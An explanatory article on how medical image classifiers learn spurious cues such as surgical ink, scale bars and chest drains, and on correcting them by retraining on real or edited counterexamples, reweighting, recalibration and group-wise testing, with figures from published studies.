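# Correcting a diagnostic model by retraining it on counterexamples, and checking that the correction held

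## What does it mean for a diagnostic model to hold a misconception?

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes a medical image, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns a probability that the patient has a particular disease. Its developers train it on many thousands of images with known diagnoses, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. Nobody tells the model what a melanoma looks like, so it learns to use whatever features help separate the sick from the healthy in those images, including some that have nothing to do with disease. For example, if doctors often draw on the skin beside suspicious moles, the model can learn to return a higher probability of cancer when a photograph shows ink.

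A misconception is a learned link between a feature and a diagnosis that held in the training data but does not reflect the disease. The word is a figure of speech, since the model has no opinions, only numbers that raise its output when, for example, there is ink in the image. "Wrong association" is a plainer name, but research papers mostly use "shortcut" or "spurious correlation". Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) complain in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* that the inconsistent terms make related work hard to find.

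The usual remedy is to retrain the model on counterexamples, which are correctly labelled cases where the feature appears without the diagnosis, such as a benign mole with an ink mark, or the diagnosis appears without the feature. Judging whether retraining works requires knowing how the model learns the wrong association and which measurements reveal it.

### From picture to probability

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers. The models in most of the studies below are convolutional neural networks, which pass that grid through a long series of layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger patterns, and by the end the network has reduced the picture to a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, its features. A final step multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up into a score *z*, and converts the score into a probability:

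*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of zero gives 50%, and large positive scores approach 100%.

In an invented example, a model gives a benign mole a score of −1.5, which corresponds to an 18% probability of melanoma. One of the model's features detects violet ink and adds 2 to the score when ink is present. If a doctor marks the skin with this ink, the score rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, although the mole has not changed.

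That added 2 is right for the images the model was trained on. Suppose ink appears beside 30% of the melanomas in the training set and 5% of the benign moles. The odds of ink are then 30 to 70 among melanomas and 5 to 95 among benign moles, a ratio of about 8. If ink is otherwise unrelated to how the mole looks, the added amount that best predicts the training diagnoses is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.1. If the model is then used in a clinic where a nurse marks every second mole before photographing it, regardless of its appearance, ink is equally common among melanomas and benign moles. The ratio is 1, so the right weight for ink is its logarithm, 0.

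Doctors need a decision as well as a probability, so the software flags every case that scores above a set threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold tends to lower sensitivity and raise specificity. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* reports this effect for a commercial product that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. With a cut-off of 6 on the product's confidence score, sensitivity was 0.70 and specificity 0.95. With a cut-off of 10, sensitivity fell to 0.30 and specificity rose to 0.99. Only 2% of the patients had a collapsed lung, so even at a specificity of 0.95, fewer than one in four flagged patients had one.

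A third measure, the AUC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and random ordering gives 0.5. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss an error that matters here. If ink added the same amount to every score, the AUC would not change, but specificity at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

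### The ink beside the mole

Something close to that happened in the best-known case. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without a gentian violet surgical marking. They made a third set of images by cropping out the ink by hand. They then scored all three sets with a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images of skin growths.

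| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Specificity | 84.1% | 45.8% | 97.2% |
| False alarms among 107 benign moles | 17 | 58 | 3 |
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

(The false-alarm counts follow from the specificities.)

Sensitivity rose by only one melanoma, from 22 caught to 23, which is too small a change to support any conclusion. Specificity fell because the ink made the network flag 41 more benign moles. Melanomas made up 22 of the 39 lesions it flagged without ink and 23 of the 81 it flagged with ink. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so the network still mostly ranked melanomas above moles, and a reader who saw only the AUC would have thought the ink had little effect.

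The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, while the clean, unmarked photographs had produced 17, so cropping must have done more than remove ink. Perhaps other things in the surrounding skin were also raising scores, or perhaps the network does better when the lesion fills the frame. Only the comparison between marked and unmarked photographs isolates the effect of the ink.

Winkler and colleagues used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, to link the extra false alarms to the blue markings. To explain the association, they suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training. This is plausible because doctors tend to mark the lesions they mean to cut out. But the training images are proprietary, so nobody outside the company could count how many melanomas and how many benign moles had ink beside them. The experiment establishes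 that ink raised the scores, but the origin of the association is still inferred, though with good reason.

Two years later the same group ran a better-controlled version with scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to an image. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, again used 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They pasted six manufacturers' bars onto the images digitally, which left the lesion and the lighting unchanged. They tested FotoFinder's Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial network. Without a bar, its specificity was 87.9%, or 13 false alarms. Four of the six bars lowered the specificity to between 43.9% and 0%. At 0%, the software classified all 107 benign moles as melanomas. Two bars also significantly reduced the AUC, in the worse case to 0.520, so the scores hardly distinguished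 melanomas from moles.

Only some of the scale bars did harm. A model can learn a wrong association with one ruler design and not another, so a tester who tried a single harmless bar would have concluded that the product could handle scale bars.

The product still performed well on average. In *Man against machine reloaded (2019)*, which gave the doctors less artificial conditions and a broader range of diagnoses, Moleanalyzer pro performed as well as most dermatologists, although the more experienced ones often did better.

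### Why an ordinary test does not find the fault

Developers normally shuffle their images, train on most of them and test on the rest. This catches a model that has only memorised its training images, because memorised answers don't help with new ones, but it misses a wrong association. The test images come from the same hospitals, with the same habits, so ink appears beside melanomas in them too.

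*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned position and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in those pictures favours shape, the rule a human would choose.

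Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain such regularities. They describe a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and then relied heavily on each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

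Sorting the cases into four groups, by whether the disease is present and whether the feature is present, exposes the fault. No public count of these groups exists for the images behind the mole product, but *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) gives one for 4,758 chest X-rays, selected so that half had a collapsed lung and half did not. The feature there is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out. Each cell in the table gives the group in the mole case, then its counterpart on the X-rays with the number of images.

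| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Disease present** | Melanoma with ink; collapsed lung with drain (1,753) | Melanoma without ink; collapsed lung without drain (626) |
| **Disease absent** | Benign mole with ink; no collapsed lung, but a drain (266) | Benign mole without ink; no collapsed lung, no drain (2,113) |

A rule that ignores the lungs and reports a collapsed lung whenever there is a drain is right about 1,753 patients with the disease and 2,113 without it, or 81% of the total. It is wrong about every patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, and every patient with a drain and no collapsed lung. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handles worst, is therefore zero. No developer would sell this rule, but a real model can rely on it in part and appear more accurate as a result.

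The same arithmetic shows how a test can miss the problem with ink. Suppose 5% of the benign moles in a test set have ink beside them. With the specificities that Winkler's group measured, overall specificity would be 82.2%, against 84.1% with no ink. That two-point drop would be easy to overlook. Ink also raises the model's scores for melanomas, so if most of the ink is beside melanomas, the fault may improve the test results.

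*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) gave this problem its name in medicine. "Hidden stratification" means that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases, and the paper reports differences in performance of up to 20% on subsets that matter clinically. For example, the label "collapsed lung" doesn't separate treated cases from untreated ones, so an average over the label mixes the two.

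### Chest drains and the untreated patient

The drain is a more misleading feature than ink because it does carry information about the disease. It is the standard treatment for a collapsed lung, so a patient who has one has very likely had the disease. But that information comes from the doctor who put the drain in. A model that relies on it reports a diagnosis someone has already made, and does worst on untreated patients, the ones the detector is meant to find.

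To measure the effect, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained a network on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and varied only the make-up of the test set. Each version had 300 patients with a collapsed lung and 300 without, and none of those without the disease had a drain. The AUC was 0.77 when none of the diseased patients had drains, 0.81 when half did, and 0.85 when all did. On X-rays from a different collection, NIH-CXR14, the same network did worse overall and the gap was wider, with an AUC of 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. Oakden-Rayner's group had earlier reported 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without for a network trained on NIH-CXR14. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that the measured performance of CheXNet, another chest X-ray classifier, also rose notably with the proportion of patients with drains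 in the test set.

Li and colleagues divided the diseased cases into four equal bands by the volume of trapped air. Drains were slightly more common in the smallest band (77%) than in the largest (71%). At least for their images, this is evidence against the idea that patients with drains have bigger collapses, which are easier to see.

Better evidence comes from patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung, a group that the test sets in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* left out. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that their model's probability of collapsed lung was consistently higher when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the disease. They also traced to this association a previously unexplained difference in how well such models perform on men and women. Among CheXpert patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of the men and 14.7%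 of the women had a drain. When Olesen's group evened out the drains between the sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

Newer models have the problem too, though its size is unclear. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which six models trained on images and medical text together all did better on X-rays with drains. In the paper's own test of one of them, MedCLIP, the gap was small, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is less reassuring than it seems, because everyone in the drain group had a drain, whether or not they had the disease, and AUC doesn't change when every score in a group rises equally. The drain labels were also unreliable. An automatic labeller supplied them for patients without the disease, and when the team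 looked at five images, three labelled "no drain" had a clearly visible drain.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tried to train this association out of a detector before most of these studies appeared.

### What changes once the model is in use

Researchers can retrain a model in the laboratory as often as they like, but a deployed model, one that clinics already use on patients, has fixed weights. It makes the same mistake on the same image every time, and a doctor who overrules it doesn't change it. To correct it, the manufacturer has to replace it with a new version, called an update.

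Some remedies leave the model unchanged. In its two studies, Winkler's group recommends keeping ink and scale bars out of images meant for the software. *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a paper on removing such associations from melanoma classifiers, objects that changing every dermatologist's habits is highly unrealistic and might make their own work worse. Cropping worked well in the ink study, but someone has to do it, and *Skin Deep Unlearning* quotes a warning from Winkler's group that processing an image beforehand can itself introduce errors. The manufacturer can also help users notice the problem. The online version of FotoFinder's *Moleanalyzer pro* now offers a heat map beside the score, which the company says helps to show whether artifacts influenced the result. The doctor still has to look at the map, recognise that the ink affected the score, and decide what the probability would have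 been without it.

Retraining removes that burden from the doctor, but it can also change the scores of moles that never had ink near them, because the weights that respond to ink sit among millions of others that the network uses for every image. Clinicians who have used the old version for a year have some sense of when to trust it. The new version may raise fewer false alarms over ink and still miss a melanoma that the old one caught, and clinicians would see no warning of this on the screen.

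## Which counterexamples does the model need, and how is it retrained on them?

Retraining runs the algorithm that trained the model in the first place, and that algorithm has no setting for "ignore the ink". Developers can only choose which images go in and how much each one counts, and they aim for a set in which ink no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. The work has six steps:

1. Confirm that the model responds to the feature.
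2. Sort the training images into the four groups and count them.
3. Find or make more images for the groups that are too small.
4. Set some counterexamples aside for testing.
5. Retrain on the rest.
6. Recalibrate the probabilities and choose a new threshold.

Counting can't replace testing the model itself, because a lopsided training set doesn't always produce a wrong association. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, trained classifiers to detect one object in photographs where a second object nearly always accompanied it. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the classifier lost little or no accuracy on photographs where the two objects appeared independently. They also found classifiers that relied on objects almost unrelated to the target in the training data. To test for this reliance, they hid the second object and counted how often the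 answer changed. Hiding the people in photographs of people with tennis rackets changed a racket detector's answer 63% of the time. For ink, the equivalent test is to compare the model's answers on marked and unmarked photographs of the same mole.

### What one counterexample does to the ink weight

Take only the model's final step, and suppose that one feature equals 1 when there is ink and 0 when there isn't. After each image, the usual training algorithm changes the weight on that feature by

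Δ*w* = *η* (*y* − *p*) × ink

Here *y* is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a benign mole, *p* is the model's probability, and *η* is the learning rate, a small number that scales every step. A benign mole with ink that the model scores at 62% lowers the weight by 0.62*η*. A melanoma with ink that it scores at 90% raises the weight by 0.10*η*. Images without ink don't change the weight.

The weight settles where the upward and downward pushes cancel, so its final value depends on the number of marked images of each kind. A real network spreads its response to ink over many features, and its earlier layers change too, but the pushes balance in the same way.

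### How many marked benign moles are enough?

Suppose a training set has 1,000 melanomas, 300 of them with ink, and 9,000 benign lesions, 90 of them with ink. Assume again that, for a given diagnosis, ink is unrelated to how the lesion looks. The weight on ink is then the logarithm of an odds ratio, as before, but here it helps to split it into one part for images with ink and one for images without. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, give the formula for each part. Their paper is about text, but the result is general. A feature with value *s* shifts the log-odds of disease (the score *z*) by

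*λ*(*s*) = ln [ P(*s* | disease) / P(*s* | no disease) ]

Ink therefore adds ln(0.30/0.01), or about 3.4, and its absence adds ln(0.70/0.99), or about −0.35. The weight on ink is the difference between a marked and an unmarked photograph of the same lesion, about 3.75.

Ink becomes uninformative when it is as common among benign lesions as among melanomas. If developers add *x* marked benign images, the rates match when (90 + *x*)/(9,000 + *x*) = 0.30, so *x* is about 3,730. The table also shows the effect of adding 9,000.

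| | Original set | 3,730 added | 9,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions with ink | 1% | 30% | 50.5% |
| Shift in log-odds from ink | +3.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shift from absence of ink | −0.35 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Melanomas as a share of the set | 10% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Probability for a marked lesion of neutral appearance | 77% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| Probability for an unmarked one | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

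The 77% and the 7.3% in the first column are the shares of melanoma among marked and unmarked training images. According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026), the whole problem is that ordinary training gives the model one starting probability for images with the feature and another for images without it.

With 9,000 added images, the model is over-corrected and treats ink as evidence against melanoma. It gives a melanoma whose own appearance adds 3 to the log-odds a probability of 61% without ink and 40% with ink, so a clinic that flags everything above 50% would miss it because someone had marked it. This is worse than the mistake the developers set out to fix, since a false alarm usually leads to a biopsy, while a missed melanoma can be fatal.

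In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to edit real chest X-rays, adding only one disease per edited image. They then trained a detector for several diseases on the real and edited images together. The detector tended to underrate one disease when another was present, which they call "negative shortcut learning".

Developers could also balance the set by adding unmarked melanomas. They would need about 29,000 more to bring the share of melanomas with ink down to 1%, because the 300 marked ones stay in the set. Deleting 293 of the marked melanomas would achieve the same balance, but would lose nearly a third of the melanoma images, which are the rarest and most valuable. Adding marked benign moles is the most efficient correction here, though only because ink is more common on melanomas. When a feature is more common in healthy patients, the useful counterexamples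 are diseased patients who have it.

The figure of 3,730 depends on the independence assumption, which is doubtful for ink. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions that doctors may be more likely to outline suspicious-looking lesions. If so, the marked benign moles in an archive look more suspicious than the average benign mole. Adding thousands of them would train the model to discount ink and also, to some degree, the irregular borders and colours that led doctors to mark them. The calculation is good enough to show whether developers need hundreds of images or thousands, but they still have to measure the ink effect again after retraining.

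### Where the images come from

The archive is the obvious source of marked benign moles, but it may not contain many. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports ink in only 621 of the 25,331 skin-lesion photographs in ISIC 2019, a widely used public collection. Even if all 621 were benign, they would supply a sixth of the images the example calls for.

Checking every image by hand is slow, so other groups train a second network to find the feature. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, had an AI coding agent build a pneumothorax detector from the NIH ChestX-ray14 archive, which has no labels for chest drains. A clinician had warned about drains, so the agent first trained a drain detector on a small labelled set. It found every drain in the held-out images and classified 97.1% of those images correctly.

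Those figures are less reassuring when the feature is rare. A detector that catches all ink and raises a false alarm on 3% of clean images would find all 90 marked benign lesions in the example, but it would also flag 267 unmarked ones, so only a quarter of the flagged images would be real counterexamples. A person should check all 357 images, which can be done in an afternoon. Kina and Petersen's drain detector was weaker, with an AUC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, so they kept only X-rays with very high or very low drain scores and discarded the rest. This gives cleaner labels but favours drains that are easy to see, and a model retrained on those may still respond to faint ones.

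New photographs avoid the labelling problem, because the photographer knows whether there is ink. If someone marks the moles at random, ink also stops being a sign that a clinician found the mole suspicious. But it is hard to collect enough new photographs. *Efficacy of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network System for Melanoma Diagnosis* describes a product trained on 37,688 images and then retrained with 339 images from one Spanish hospital. New photographs can also introduce another wrong association. If all the marked benign moles come from one clinic, the model can learn to treat that clinic's camera and lighting as signs that a mole is benign. To prevent this, the clinic also has to photograph melanomas, with and without ink.

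Editing existing images takes much less work than collecting new ones. A developer can cut out ink from one photograph and paste it beside any number of benign moles, as Winkler's group did with scale bars. A developer could also erase ink, which requires no extra images. Erasing it from 290 of the 300 marked melanomas would make ink as rare among melanomas as among benign lesions. But only 100 images would still show ink, too few for the network to learn much about it. All 290 erasures would also be on melanomas, so any smudge they left would be a perfect sign of cancer.

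Generative models could edit images without leaving visible smudges. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which builds up an image by removing noise step by step, to take rulers, chest drains and pacemakers out of medical images. But the generator learned from similar archives and may have learned the same associations. In an example from *RadEdit* (2023), an earlier editing method removed the chest drain from an X-ray along with the collapsed lung, so it failed to produce the counterexample a developer would want, a drain without a collapsed lung. *RadEdit* avoids this by using hand-drawn outlines of the collapsed lung and the drain, so that the generator changes one region and leaves the other alone.

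Cooke's group ran into the same problem. Their generator added an unrequested enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images for most of the other diseases. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited X-rays realistic, but they saw no real X-rays for comparison, and the group warns that edits may leave subtle changes that no human reader can see. A network might still detect them.

*Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) replaces lesions with generated healthy skin, and its reviewers kept 309 of the 334 results. This works for making pictures of healthy skin, but the model's task is to tell moles from melanomas, so bare skin with ink beside it is a poor substitute for a benign mole with ink beside it.

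Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, measured how much the quality of the edits matters on Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where classifiers tend to judge the bird by the background. Worst-group accuracy was 74.1% after ordinary training, 94.0% after training with exact background swaps, and 80.0% with generated ones. The generated edits failed because they left the background much as it was; they rarely damaged the bird. Across the sets with known backgrounds, only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the background from land to water or the reverse.

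### Balancing the groups with edited images

Plumb and colleagues developed SPIRE, an editing procedure that chooses the number and type of edits by counting. Suppose that 200 photographs include 90 with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person, and 90 with neither. SPIRE hides the person in 40 of the photographs with both, and the racket in another 40. It also pastes a racket into 40 of the photographs with neither, and a person into another 40. The edited copies are added to the originals, so each of the four groups now has 90 photographs and the presence of a person no longer predicts whether there is a racket.

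The procedure also accounts for traces left by editing. SPIRE hides an object by covering it with a grey box. If it hid only people, every grey box would be in a photograph with a racket, and the network could learn to associate grey boxes with rackets while keeping its old association for photographs without grey boxes. In the example, 40 of the boxes are in photographs with a racket and 40 are in photographs without one, and the same is true of pasted objects, so neither trace helps to predict whether a racket is present.

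This trick doesn't quite work for moles, since no simple edit turns a melanoma into a benign mole. For such cases, SPIRE makes an edited copy of every image, removing the feature where it is present and adding it where it is absent. In the earlier example, this produces a dataset of 2,000 melanomas and 18,000 benign lesions, half of each with ink, and the share of melanomas stays at 10%. But the editing traces are no longer balanced, since 300 of the 390 images with erased ink are melanomas. More seriously, if the network can tell pasted ink from real ink, the ink doctors use is still associated with melanoma, because it appears beside 300 melanomas and only 90 benign lesions. Developers can reduce this risk by pasting ink cut from real photographs, in many colours and positions, and by including at least some real counterexamples.

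Some weight on the feature remains if developers edit only part of the set, according to Alavi's analysis, which assumes that a random choice decides whether each edited image shows the feature. With the numbers above, the weight on ink falls from 3.75 to 0 if a coin toss decides whether each image shows ink. If developers do this to only half of the images, the weight falls to 0.67, so ink still nearly doubles the model's predicted odds of melanoma.

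SPIRE produced modest gains with small side effects on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Plumb and colleagues found 29 associations that they considered strong and corrected them all at once. The gap in detection between photographs with and without the misleading object shrank by 14%, and the gap in false detections shrank by 28%. Average precision, a summary of how well a model finds rare objects without false alarms, rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on balanced data and fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the original data.

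They also tried it on skin lesions, with coloured stickers as the misleading feature. Average precision on balanced data rose from 71.0% to 76.4%. They had too few malignant lesions with stickers to test on, so they used edited images for that group. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model's familiarity with the edits.

In a small comparison, covering the removed region of an image with a grey box worked as well as filling it with plausible background, so developers may not need an image generator. Retraining only the final layer also did slightly better than retraining every weight, though the differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

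### Making a few images count for more

A developer who has only 90 marked benign lesions can count each one many times. Reweighting multiplies an image's contribution to the training error, and the usual choice gives all four groups equal influence:

loss = Σ_*g* (1/4) × (1/*n*_*g*) × Σ_(*i* in *g*) *ℓ*_*i*

Here *n*_*g* is the number of images in group *g*, and *ℓ*_*i* is the error on image *i*. In a set of *N* images, each image has a weight of *N*/(4*n*_*g*). In the example, the weight is about 28 for a marked benign lesion, 8.3 for a marked melanoma, 3.6 for an unmarked melanoma and 0.28 for an unmarked benign lesion. Oversampling has the same average effect, but it leaves the errors unweighted and draws each image with probability 1/(4*n*_*g*), so each marked benign lesion comes up about 28 times in every 10,000 draws.

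Subsampling, as *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines it, instead discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest. Here that would leave only 360 of the 10,000 images, but training on so few can work well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, used subsampling on Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, and kept 224 of 4,795. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, against 85.5% for ordinary training on the full set. So few images were probably enough because the network had already learned general visual features from a large collection of everyday photographs. Across four benchmarks, two of images and two of text, worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for reweighting and 78.8% for subsampling.

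Idrissi's group prefers subsampling partly because reweighting performs worse if training goes on too long. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports a similar collapse when developers balance only the diagnoses, and attributes it to overfitting on the few images that are repeated often. The same could happen with ink. Weighting balances the groups without adding new moles, so after 20 passes the network has seen each of the 90 marked benign lesions about 560 times. It can learn to recognise them individually, from a hair or a freckle, and still treat ink as a sign of cancer on any other mole.

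A more elaborate method, group DRO, adjusts the weights throughout training to give the most weight to the group with the largest error. It averaged 80.5% in the same comparison, but its advantage came mainly from one of the text datasets.

Zhao's coding agent combined several of these ideas. It used its predicted drain labels to balance the training images across the four groups, and it penalised the model for features that a second network could use to recognise a drain. The model's dependence on drains, measured as a partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07, where 0 means no dependence. However, according to the agent's notes for users, sensitivity was 68% for patients without a drain and 55% for patients with one.

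Either over-correction or treatment would produce that pattern, since a partly re-expanded lung leaves less trapped air to see. The false alarms are evidence against over-correction, because 19% of them were on X-rays with drains, slightly more than the 16% the agent expected if drains had no effect.

### Starting again or carrying on

Full retraining starts with the network as it was before training on any medical images and trains it on the enlarged set. The company needs all of its original images and enough computing time to repeat the original training. Fine-tuning starts from the current weights and continues training with a small learning rate. Plumb and colleagues, for example, used 0.001 when they trained only the final layer and 0.0001 when they adjusted every weight.

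Fine-tuning is quicker, but it can make a model lose what it learned earlier. Suppose developers fine-tune on the 3,730 new images alone. All are benign, so *y* is always 0 and *y* − *p* is always negative. Every step lowers the weight on ink, but it also lowers the constant term in every score and the weights on any positive feature these moles share with melanomas. The fastest way for the algorithm to fit such a set is to classify every image as benign, so enough steps would remove the model's ability to detect melanoma along with the ink problem.

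The standard way to protect the model's detection of melanoma is to mix the new images with a large sample of the old ones, in the proportions worked out above. The real melanomas in that sample counteract training updates that would make the model worse at detecting them. A smaller learning rate or fewer training steps also limit the damage, but they limit the correction too. If the company no longer has its old images, it may be safer to keep most of the model's weights fixed.

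### New probabilities, a new threshold and a fair test

Adding benign images changes how common melanoma appears to be. With 3,730 of them the share in the training set drops from 10% to 7.3%, so if 10% of the lesions in the clinic are melanomas, every probability comes out too low. Kina and Petersen give the standard formula for moving a probability *p* from one disease rate, *π*, to another, *π*′:

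*p*′ = (*π*′/*π*) *p* / [ (*π*′/*π*) *p* + ((1 − *π*′)/(1 − *π*)) (1 − *p*) ]

This amounts to adding a constant, here about 0.35, to every score, which turns an output of 20% into 26%. Weighting the four groups equally requires a much larger correction in the other direction, because it makes melanoma look as common as benign lesions. An output of 50% then corresponds to an actual melanoma risk of 10%. No single constant can fix over-correction, since marked lesions would need a larger one than unmarked lesions.

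The old threshold was set for the model's scores before retraining, so the developers have to choose a new one, using images similar to those of the clinic's patients. They also have to decide whether a missed case or a false alarm matters more. This is easy to get wrong. In its notes, Zhao's agent recommended a threshold that favours specificity because a missed collapsed lung is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity.

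All these choices require counterexamples that the model hasn't trained on. Idrissi's group found that knowing which group each example belonged to mattered more for choosing between versions of a model than for training it. When they chose by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. The final test needs a separate set of images, because the developers have already picked the version that does best on the images used for these choices. Zhao's group kept their test set out of the agent's reach from the beginning.

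Plumb and colleagues tested on unedited photographs wherever they could, so that a model couldn't gain from recognising their edits, and searched the web for more until every group had at least 30. Thirty is a bare minimum, because if a model gets 80% of 30 images right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. In the ink example, 30 test images would also use up a third of the real marked benign lesions. All photographs of one patient, and any edited copies, have to go in the same set, either training or test, or the test will include moles the model has already seen.

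## How much of the wrong association does retraining remove?

In published experiments, retraining removed from about a fifth to most of the error caused by the wrong association, and in one case it seems to have reversed the association. The result depends on what the developers changed in the training data and on whether they tested with real features or pasted ones. The chest drain experiment is a good starting point because its test X-rays contained real drains.

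### Outlining the disease

Rueckel and colleagues gave their network more information about the disease instead of adding counterexamples. Annotators outlined the pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall on training X-rays of collapsed lungs. The network learned to locate this pocket as well as estimate the probability of a collapsed lung, so using the chest drain as a cue would help it less in training. With this method, nobody needs to know in advance which misleading features the data contain.

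The test set had 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, all from one hospital in Munich. Drains appeared in 75% of the images with a collapsed lung on one side and in 13% of those without the disease. The table compares two prototypes. Its last two rows use the same disease-free X-rays, so they differ only in the diseased patients.

| | Earlier prototype | Final prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
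| Share of diseased training images with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUC, all patients with a collapse on one side | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUC, diseased patients with a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUC, diseased patients without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The gap between patients with and without drains shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. The pocket of air was more than 2 cm wide in 28% of the images with a drain and 32% of those without, so larger collapses don't explain the gap.

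Any better detector would have narrowed the gap somewhat, because AUCs bunch together as they approach 1. A rough way to allow for this is to convert each AUC to a distance between the group averages. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, that distance is √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. On that scale, diseased patients with drains scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than those without in the earlier prototype, and 0.39 higher in the final one. The difference therefore shrank by about 40%, compared with 63% when measured in AUC.

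The hardest comparison is between patients with an untreated collapsed lung and disease-free patients who have a drain. The earlier prototype could not tell them apart, whatever the size of the collapse. The final one did significantly better, at least when the pocket of air was more than 1 cm wide.

The developers changed other things too, so it is hard to say how much of this came from the outlines. They took 58% of the final prototype's images from clinics rather than public archives, and they dropped diseased images that had only an automatically extracted label. About 2,500 training images came from the same hospital as the test set and included patients with and without drains for each diagnosis, so the final prototype had real counterexamples as well as outlines. The earlier prototype already had outlines for nearly half of its diseased images, but its AUC was 0.726, while older detectors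 with no outlines reached up to 0.778.

Rueckel and colleagues report that retraining reduced the effect of drains but did not eliminate it. They suspect that the effect persists for the smallest collapses because many were too small to outline and so never entered the training set. These models were research prototypes, but a manufacturer has also retrained a commercial detector to reduce its reliance on drains.

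### Pasting the feature onto both diagnoses

A dermoscope, the magnifier dermatologists press against the skin, has a round lens, so photographs taken through it often have black corners. In *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) collected 6,126 images without dark corners for training and validation, and 4,124 with real dark corners for testing. Half of each set were melanomas. They trained the same type of network from scratch three times, once on the clean images, once on the same images with hard-edged black corners pasted on, and once on the same images with blurred corners that look more like real ones. They added the corners to melanomas and other lesions alike, so the corners carried no information about the diagnosis.

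The effect was greatest on the 846 test images with the largest dark corners, 423 of which showed melanomas. For two of the networks, the table also gives results after software filled in the dark corners of the test images with colours from nearby skin.

| Training images | Test images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Real corners | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Hard-edged corners | Real corners | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
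| Blurred corners | Real corners | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Clean | Corners filled in | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
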